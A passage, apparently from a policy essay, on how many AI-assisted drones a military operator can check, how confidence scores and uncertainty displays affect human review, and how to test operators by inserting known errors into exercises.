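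The main argument for assigning fewer targets to each operator is the time that checking takes. In the example from testing, the search drone flagged an average of 19.4 objects in its 10-square-kilometer area. If it does so in one half-hour flight and each check takes 30 seconds, one drone requires almost 10 minutes of the operator's time. Three drones fill the half hour, with no allowance for rest or for alerts that coincide. Ten drones leave about 9 seconds per object. Yet the military is under pressure to assign more targets to each operator. Kahn and colleagues report that a 20-person Army team using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people. Some of those 2,000 people may have been catching errors.

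Showing the machine's uncertainty seems to help people who know what to do with it. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The comparable civilians responded almost the same way to both. But a confidence score can encourage operators to ignore errors the machine makes confidently. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy for fact-checking was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the uncertain ones. This policy would be dangerous for an armed drone, because a good decoy produces a high confidence score.

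Training operators on the machine's mistakes is promising, though the West Point results cannot prove that it works. CSET recommends qualification standards for users, and requalification when the technology changes. The Army could go further and test each operator by inserting known errors, such as a bus labeled as a tank, into exercises without warning. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray screening. If an operator caught 29 out of 29 errors, the Army could be 95 percent confident that they miss no more than 1 in 10 errors of that kind. The Army should repeat the test at the end of a night shift, with as many drones on the screen as the operator will have in combat.
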